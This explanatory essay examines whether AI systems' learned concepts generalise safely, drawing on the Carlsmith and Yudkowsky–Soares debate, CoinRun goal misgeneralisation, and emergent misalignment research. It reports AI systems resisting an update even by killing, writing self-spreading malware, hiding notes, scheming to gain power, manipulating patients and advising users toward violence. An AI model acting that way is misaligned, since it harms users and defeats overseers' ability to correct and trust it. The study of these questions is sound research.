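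The dog and hen examples are good warnings about choosing the wrong measure, but they don't show failure in new surroundings. The bullying hen did what the breeders had measured, under the same conditions, so choosing the measure carefully would have prevented the problem. For the cow on the beach, the measure was fine and the problem was the missing pictures. The analogy is more useful when a breeder asks how an animal bred in one setting will behave in another, but these examples don't settle that.

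Training seems to work most like the learning a person does over a lifetime. Both brains and networks start with many connections that hold little specific knowledge, change them in small steps, and learn partly by prediction and partly by reward. The comparison is also practical because researchers can give people and networks the same unfamiliar cases, which nobody can do with natural selection.

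*Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, by Buckman, lists several large differences between how language models are trained and how people learn. A language model trains on far more text than any person reads. It needs many examples to learn a skill by fine-tuning, while a person may need one explanation, and training it on one skill can wreck another. Buckman concludes that gradient descent is the wrong thing to compare with human learning. He proposes that gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and that human learning corresponds to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples or instructions in its input without any change to its weights.

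He supports this with mathematics showing that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, which makes evolution a slow and noisy form of gradient ascent. But he also points out a difficulty for his view. Language models have more parameters than human DNA can account for, and a model at the start of a conversation knows vastly more than a newborn baby.

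If Buckman's comparison were right, much of the argument from reach would survive its main objection, which is that a network with fixed weights has stopped learning. Weights that are like a genome only have to produce a good learner. That learner can still form new concepts from its input, as people did with physics, so the weights don't have to contain a concept that fits every new case.

How much this helps depends on how good in-context learning is, and the evidence is mixed. Lepori and colleagues found inert word maps, which suggests that it is limited. But the proofs of 2026 suggest that it can work well, at least in a field where a checker can reject wrong steps.

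## How reliable an AI's concepts must be for its conduct to be safe

An AI system that acts on people's behalf relies on concepts such as "honest" and "harmful", and an error in one of those could do much more harm than failing to recognize a cow on a beach. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to be disastrous if its motives differ from the ones its developers intended. Carlsmith replied in November 2025 that safe conduct does not require such a close match, because an AI's concepts only need to work on the cases it actually encounters.

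### The argument from alien drives

Carlsmith reduces the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to three premises:

1. Current methods produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives, which happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that would satisfy these drives best is one that people would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, could take over and reshape the world to satisfy them.

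Developers can't directly give an AI a wish to help people. They can only reward signs of helpfulness, such as human approval. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* warns that an AI with more power than it had in training might best satisfy its drives with something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face extreme cases, where most AI misbehavior occurs, because it would have options that no person or AI has had before.

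They think the drives of existing models already look strange. Another supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, lists incidents, mostly from 2025. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. In an invented scenario, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.

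The list is good evidence that models do things their developers never intended. It doesn't show how often they do, because it collects the worst cases and researchers designed some of the scenarios to provoke such behaviour. Anthropic reported that extreme actions were rare in the final version of Opus 4. Carlsmith adds that in most such incidents the models were pursuing goals people easily recognise, such as completing a task, and that he has not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a truly alien goal.

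He also thinks people who worry about alignment often count the evidence one-sidedly. If odd behaviour in new conditions supports the argument, good behaviour there should count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares give good behaviour little weight because developers train for it, so a friendly model and a model that merely plays a friendly character would look the same. Discounting good behaviour for this reason is reasonable in ordinary conversations, but less so in situations that training did not cover.

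### Concepts that only have to sort actions

Carlsmith largely accepts the argument when it is applied to an AI that pursues a long-term goal as hard as it possibly can, and he grants that such an AI's goal has to be exactly right. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to take rogue actions, such as resisting shutdown.

In such an AI, a concept like honesty works as a filter on actions. The AI rejects any action that involves lying, even if this means it will tell five lies later. It does not try to minimise the number of lies in the world or to be as honest as possible. Carlsmith expects a slightly wrong concept to do less damage as a filter than as a target to maximise, much as a network can recognise unfamiliar cats well enough and still fail badly at producing the most cat-like image possible.

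Carlsmith compares two tasks. In the first, an AI finds the pictures in a set that contain cats and chooses one. In the second, it finds the options that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions and chooses one. Image classifiers make errors that no person would make, but they are still useful on pictures unlike their training data. Carlsmith sees no clear difference in principle between the two tasks, as long as the training labels are accurate and the AI isn't deliberately misleading its developers.

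Suppose one AI is guided by honesty and another by "schmonesty", a made-up concept that agrees with honesty on every training case but differs on some others. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts also agree on the dangerous cases it will meet, or if its mistakes in those cases are not catastrophic. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little, but someone who trusts one honest person in an unusual situation has no particular reason to expect another to lie in it.

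The comparison with classifiers is weaker when someone searches for the classifier's mistakes, as Reznik and colleagues did. An AI that plans ahead runs a similar search on its own filter, because it looks for effective ways to do its task and carries out only the plans that pass. When the filter blocks one plan, the AI finds a similar one that the filter happens to allow. Alignment researchers call this problem the nearest unblocked neighbour.

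Suppose a planner searches for plans that would serve its task well, and its filter misjudges each harmful one independently with the same small probability. The more harmful plans the search finds, the more likely the filter is to misjudge at least one.

| Harmful plans found | Chance that at least one passes, if the filter misses 1 in 10,000 | Chance that at least one passes, if the filter misses 1 in a million |
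| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

The same arithmetic helped the agents that searched for mathematical proofs, because they needed only one success. A filter that looks excellent on single cases can be inadequate for a system that considers very many plans, since one failure may be enough to make its conduct unsafe.

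Carlsmith treats the nearest unblocked neighbour as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is how much weight an AI gives its values, since it may care about honesty and still decide that a particular lie is worth telling. He thinks developers can reduce the nearest-neighbour problem by restricting which harmful options are available, which amounts to moving up the table. He also points out that perfectly human concepts would not remove it, because an AI with flawless human virtues and a strong long-term goal could still look for a virtuous route to power. A plan that wrongly passes the filter may also involve only a white lie, which is much less serious than taking over the world.

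A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that current training would produce a filter of this kind. On this view, training would mostly make an AI good at achieving outcomes and add rules as an outer layer. The part that plans would then treat an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing the task.

### The first critical try

Carlsmith concedes that less human-like concepts make an AI harder to predict. If people knew that a network recognised cats exactly as they do, they could confidently predict how it would classify nearly any picture. With an alien concept, they have to rely on tests. He thinks an AI that might destroy the world should meet a radically higher standard of reliability than an image classifier.

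Tests can support only limited confidence. If an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar cases is below 0.03%. A rate just under that limit would still mean almost 300 failures in a million decisions. The limit also applies only to cases like the tests, and developers can safely test an AI only where it has no real chance to do catastrophic harm.

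At some point they may use the AI where it does have that chance, and its good conduct has to carry over on this first critical try. Carlsmith sees two ways strange motives could make the try fail. An AI might be scheming, which means behaving well in tests to gain power later. Or its good behaviour might be genuine but break down in the new conditions. For example, having more ways to act could reveal that its refusals were shallow, or learning more about the world could change how its concepts apply.

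Yudkowsky and Soares expect the new conditions to be radically unlike training. Carlsmith thinks the difference could be made much smaller. Developers could bring a system to its final level of capability while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at that level before giving it any. Or they could review a random sample of its work and keep training it on the results. If the AI cannot tell which cases they will review, the dangerous cases look the same to it as the ones it is trained on.

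Both proposals need developers to judge the AI's work accurately, and neither rules out scheming. Carlsmith says that relying on powerful AIs with strange drives would be extremely dangerous, and he wants to use earlier AIs to find a way to avoid doing so.

Carlsmith's reply shows that strange concepts do not by themselves make disaster nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares would also need to show that a slightly wrong filter usually leads to a dangerous bid for power, and Carlsmith says he has not seen an argument for this. But his reply doesn't estimate how likely the filter is to hold, so it gives much less reason to expect safety than to doubt that disaster is nearly certain.

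### Knowing a concept and being moved by it

An AI can understand what people mean by "harm" without avoiding it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that AIs will mostly not pick up preferences from the concepts in their training text.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chatbots that feed a vulnerable user's delusions, even though the same models readily classify this as harmful and unethical when asked in the abstract. They offer two explanations. Six hours into a conversation, the model may have trouble accessing what it learned about psychosis, or it may be pursuing something else, such as a certain kind of user satisfaction. In the first case, its concept of harm has failed in an unfamiliar context. In the second, the concept works but has too little influence on what the model does. A probe for harm that still worked deep into such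 conversations could help distinguish the two cases.

The standard demonstration of a trained agent pursuing the wrong target comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right.

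When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

The number of coins collected can hide the failure, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

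More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level also enabled the agent to find coins anywhere. Adding a few pictures of cows on beaches to the training data helps the cow network in the same way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risk by the share of cases in which the intended goal and its substitute call for different behavior. The danger is greatest when that share is close to zero in training and close to one in use.

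CoinRun shows clearly that an agent's skills can carry over to new situations when its goal does not. It is weaker evidence that an agent can have a concept of something without pursuing it, because this agent may never have had a useful concept of the coin. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin, and the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

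The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it each of the 114 times it got there.

### Narrow fine-tuning that changed conduct broadly

Large language models have concepts of harm and honesty, but fine-tuning can still change how they act on those concepts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly, and arguing for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers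 have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and a taste for unpopular music.

Most studies measure the effect with a few dozen questions or fewer and use another language model to grade the answers. Domingues and colleagues built a test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They applied it to eight models with public weights, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets.

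The researchers left out test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice is only repeating its training when it gives more. For 12 of the datasets, they also fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. These copies showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused the effect, not fine-tuning in general. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

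Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads. One account is that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona", a type of character that the model learned from human text. Another is that the model picks up the intent that the data imply, and a third is that the spread comes from the training process itself.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found general misalignment easier to learn than narrow misalignment. This resembles the problem with the cow pictures. If the fine-tuning data contain only bad medical answers, "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice" fit them equally well, and the broader rule may be simpler for the network.

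That would explain why the effect spreads, but not why some questions bring it out much more than others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it depends on how much a question resembles the fine-tuning data. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and recorded the activations that each produced in a model before fine-tuning. They then calculated

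distance = 1 − cos(activations for the prompt, average activations for the fine-tuning prompts).

A language model scored how evil the models' answers were. After fine-tuning, answers tended to be more evil the closer the prompt was to the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, there was almost no such relationship (−0.07).

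Predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate than −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 similar prompts and reported the layer with the strongest result. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions, also from activations before fine-tuning, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the fine-tuning data while keeping the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice. Such changes cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If a model had simply learned "be harmful", the format should have mattered much less.

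They also found no single direction for misalignment shared by all the fine-tuned models. In one model family, the directions produced by fine-tuning on medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those produced by medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on medical advice made it more misaligned.

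Li and colleagues conclude that the persona account is wrong, partly because instructing a model to play an evil character makes its answers worse by an amount unrelated to the distance between the question and the fine-tuning data. This is evidence that fine-tuning does not completely switch the model's character, but fine-tuning could still strengthen a persona that some prompts bring out more than others. Distance is also better at predicting where bad behaviour will appear than at explaining why insecure code leads to violent advice. The best current explanation combines the findings that a broad rule is easier to learn than a narrow one and that its influence fades as questions become less like the fine-tuning data.

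Some of the reported effects are fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples. Most of that recovery came from a difference in answer length, and once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

Emergent misalignment supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, since developers who train a narrow behaviour can unintentionally change a model's conduct elsewhere. But the resulting behaviour isn't very alien. A model that recommends violence for quick cash resembles a film villain, which fits Carlsmith's observation that misbehaving models mostly show motives and personas that people recognise.

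### Concepts that no fact extends to new cases

In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the researchers wanted it to find yellow things or lines. They could easily have decided this, but for some human concepts, people have not decided what they want.

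In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People who share values today might extend them to this case in different ways, and there may be no fact about which extension is correct. Philosophers often seek a reflective equilibrium by adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. An AI could do this with perfect consistency and arrive at an idea of "harm" that most people would still reject after careful thought.

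The usual tests of reliability don't work when nobody has settled what the correct labels should be. To calculate a detector's AUC, a researcher needs correctly labeled examples.

Carlsmith is most concerned about manipulation. Suppose an AI is advising a patient about an operation. It can truthfully say that 90 in 100 patients survive or that 10 in 100 die, and it can predict that this patient will accept after hearing the first and refuse after hearing the second. Saying both may not help if the order also decides the answer. Human doctors can rarely predict a patient so well, so ordinary ideas about manipulation were never developed for this situation. The AI can't always ask people what they would prefer, because its wording may also determine their answer. There may also be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated for a person to follow.

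Building a safe AI does not require answering most of these questions first. It takes no subtle philosophy to see that killing people and lying about one's motives are wrong. The stakes also often fall as cases get stranger. It may be unclear whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the pattern probably has little of what people value in life. Carlsmith would leave many difficult cases until people have trustworthy AIs to help with them. The question of what counts as manipulation is harder to postpone, because people will be talking to those same AIs while they work on the other cases.

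A superintelligent AI would know how people would extend their concept of manipulation, so the main difficulty is getting it to extend the concept that way itself. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that philosophers disagree so much that many of their methods must be wrong. The commenter argues that developers would then have to impose one tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole range of disagreement, and finds neither acceptable.

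### Correcting an AI's desires too much or too little

People can consult their own feelings when they apply an old concept to a new case. Steven Byrnes doubts that an AI could do the same if it learned mainly by trial and reward, as he expects future systems to. He divides such an AI's learning into two processes. One updates its beliefs, for instance when it learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates its desires, as when a person tries an activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

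If the second process runs for too long, the AI's desires come to match its reward so closely that they include any mistakes developers made in defining it. For example, an AI rewarded for human approval might learn to threaten people until they approve.

Developers could instead give the AI a desire for something like "human flourishing" and then stop updating its desires. But its beliefs would keep changing, which would change the associations that make up the concept. When a new technology creates a situation that fits some parts of "flourishing" and not others, a person can think it over and notice how each possibility feels. The AI has no such feelings unless developers have built in something like human social instincts. Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good", so whatever they judge good will seem to them to fit the concept.

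Stopping at the right moment may not be possible, because an AI could learn an unwanted desire before the intended one. "Don't get caught misleading people" has more immediate consequences in training than "don't mislead people", and may be just as simple. Byrnes thinks pausing only some updates is more promising. He suspects that human compassion works a little like this, with people learning it mostly in the presence of others and not unlearning it when they are alone.

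Some readers of Byrnes's argument replied that current language models already make sensible moral judgements about unfamiliar cases. Byrnes agrees that today's models are basically fine, and credits this to their training on human writing. He does not count their answers about science-fiction scenarios as evidence that their judgement extends beyond that training, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He worries about later systems that learn much more from reward and much less from imitating people.
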